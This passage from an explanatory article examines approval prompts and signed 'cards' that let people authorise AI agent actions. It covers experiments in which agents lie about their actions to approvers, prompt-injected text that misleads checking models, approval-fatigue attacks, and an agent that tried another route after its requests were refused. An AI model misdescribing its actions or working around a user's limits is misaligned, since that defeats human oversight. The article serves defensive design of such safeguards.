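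Matching digests also leave gaps. The person sees the attachment's name but not its contents. OASNT can add a third digest that covers the whole request to the mail service, which would detect a file swapped after signing but not one swapped before. If the recipient is a mailing list, someone could also add an outsider to it after the person approves the email. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this kind of problem stale consent and proposes trying out risky actions first so that people can approve their effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that cancels an approval if the relevant circumstances change. For example, if a company blocks a supplier after someone approves the supplier's invoice, the approval no longer permits the payment.

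Thallapelly acknowledges that a signature can't prove that anyone read or understood the text. The token also includes the phone's report on whether its software is intact, but a fully compromised phone could falsify that report.

### Whether the approver relies on the card

Kodathala and colleagues built a similar working system. A gateway creates the card from the pending call, a key on the user's phone signs a digest of that call, and the gateway runs only its stored copy of the call. They replayed 609 attack cases in which the agent lied about what it was doing, using a simulated approver who compared the displayed action with the task. When the agent wrote the description, 54% of attacks got through. With the card, 3% got through, all of them actions that the company's policy allowed without asking for approval.

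The card also had a box for the agent's explanation, labelled as untrusted. For a simulated approver who believed that explanation, the card made no difference, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the box reduced this to 5%. Leaving out the explanation therefore seems wise unless tests show that people ignore it.

When language models acted as approvers in a separate test, the card raised the share of attacks they refused from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless actions, up from none. Placeholder text, which the researchers had used instead of real message bodies, caused most of these refusals.

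Showing the card on a phone was no better than showing it on the agent's own computer, but the simulated attackers never took over that computer's display. An intruder in the orchestrator might well take it over, and a separate phone would then be useful.

### Should people state their intent or should a model infer it?

All these designs rely on a person to decide, whereas some earlier ones use a second model to infer whether an action fits the request. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that people should state their intent directly. They reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026.

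They argue that ordinary requests are imprecise. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change, so a model that checks actions against it has to guess. A better model may not help, because the answer may depend on something the user never wrote down. An attacker may also be able to mislead the checking model with the same planted text that misled the agent. Ordinary software can enforce a written rule, such as one that lets the agent read files only in one folder, without guessing.

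Finally, they argue that developers have already made this choice. Of the 21 systems, 16 let users set boundaries, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 let users write rules. None uses a model to check each action against the user's request.

The argument from written rules is the most convincing. In the sales example, a model would have to work out who belongs to the leadership team, while a fixed list of addresses already identifies them. But users can't specify every permission in advance, as Wang, Li and Tian note. They add that many products accept rules in ordinary language and rely on the agent to obey them, which is little protection if the agent is compromised.

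The argument from adoption is weaker, because developers may prefer approval prompts simply because they are easy to build or shift responsibility to the user. The count is also already dated, since Claude Code's auto mode now lets a model decide when to ask the user.

Written rules and approval prompts should also be treated separately, although Wang, Li and Tian count both as direct expressions of intent. Writing a list of permitted recipients requires a user to think about who should get the report, whereas a user who clicks "approve" for the fortieth time that day may not have read the prompt. Wang, Li and Tian recognise this problem and conclude that no existing method offers strong protection without demanding much of the user.

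### Evidence of approval fatigue

According to tianpan.co (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its more recent figure is 97%. A careful person would also approve almost all prompts if almost all the proposed actions were legitimate, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. A better test is how many harmful actions people refuse, which these figures don't measure.

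*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) gives more direct evidence from people who review code written by agents. Over time, these reviewers approved more of the code while writing 28% fewer comments on specific lines. They may have learned that the agents were reliable, which would justify some of the change. But the rise in approvals tended to go with the drop in comments, and according to the paper, habit is the better explanation.

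*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Some cases involved both. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often prompts prevented damage.

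Refusing a request may not be enough to enforce a limit either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes a software practitioner who turned down several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. A written rule would have covered the new approach too, if software outside the agent had enforced it.

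Approval prompts that show an action's consequences may help people decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a display of an action's consequences with a log containing the same evidence. People using the display understood the situation better, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions, but the study was too small to confirm the difference in unsafe approvals.

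### Which actions merit a prompt

An attacker can exploit fatigue by sending many requests until the user approves one. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this always worked when the system set no limits. With limits, including one pending request per session and a lockout after three refusals, it still worked 45% to 60% of the time. The system therefore has to choose carefully what to ask about, as well as limit the number of prompts.

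*Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent system that works alongside a user, has a model request approval for irreversible or potentially harmful actions, but not for harmless searches or creating ordinary files. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets agents read anything they need and change files in the user's own project. They must request approval before making riskier changes elsewhere or submitting a computing job, and jobs need approval even if the user has turned off routine prompts.

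Whether someone can undo an action is a good starting point for deciding when to ask for approval, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests including this information in the prompt. But an irreversible action doesn't always need an approval prompt. Nobody can recall the sales email once it is sent, but if the user has already approved a fixed list of recipients, software can check the addresses without interrupting anyone. Similarly, a company that never allows exports of its customer table should block them without asking.

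Asking the user is most useful when no rule settles the matter and the user is likely to know the answer. For example, if the sales email has an unfamiliar address on it, the user knows who should receive the report. Asking for approval to run an unreadable program is much less useful, because the user can't predict what it will do any better than the software can. Running the program in a sandbox would usually be safer.

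The prompt should also reflect earlier steps. If the agent has already copied customer records into the report, a prompt that reads only "Send the report to Ana and Ben?" omits the most important fact, which is that the report contains those records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a system that tracks where data came from and shows the user what the next action would complete. Like a provenance record, this tracking is reliable only if it happens outside the orchestrator.
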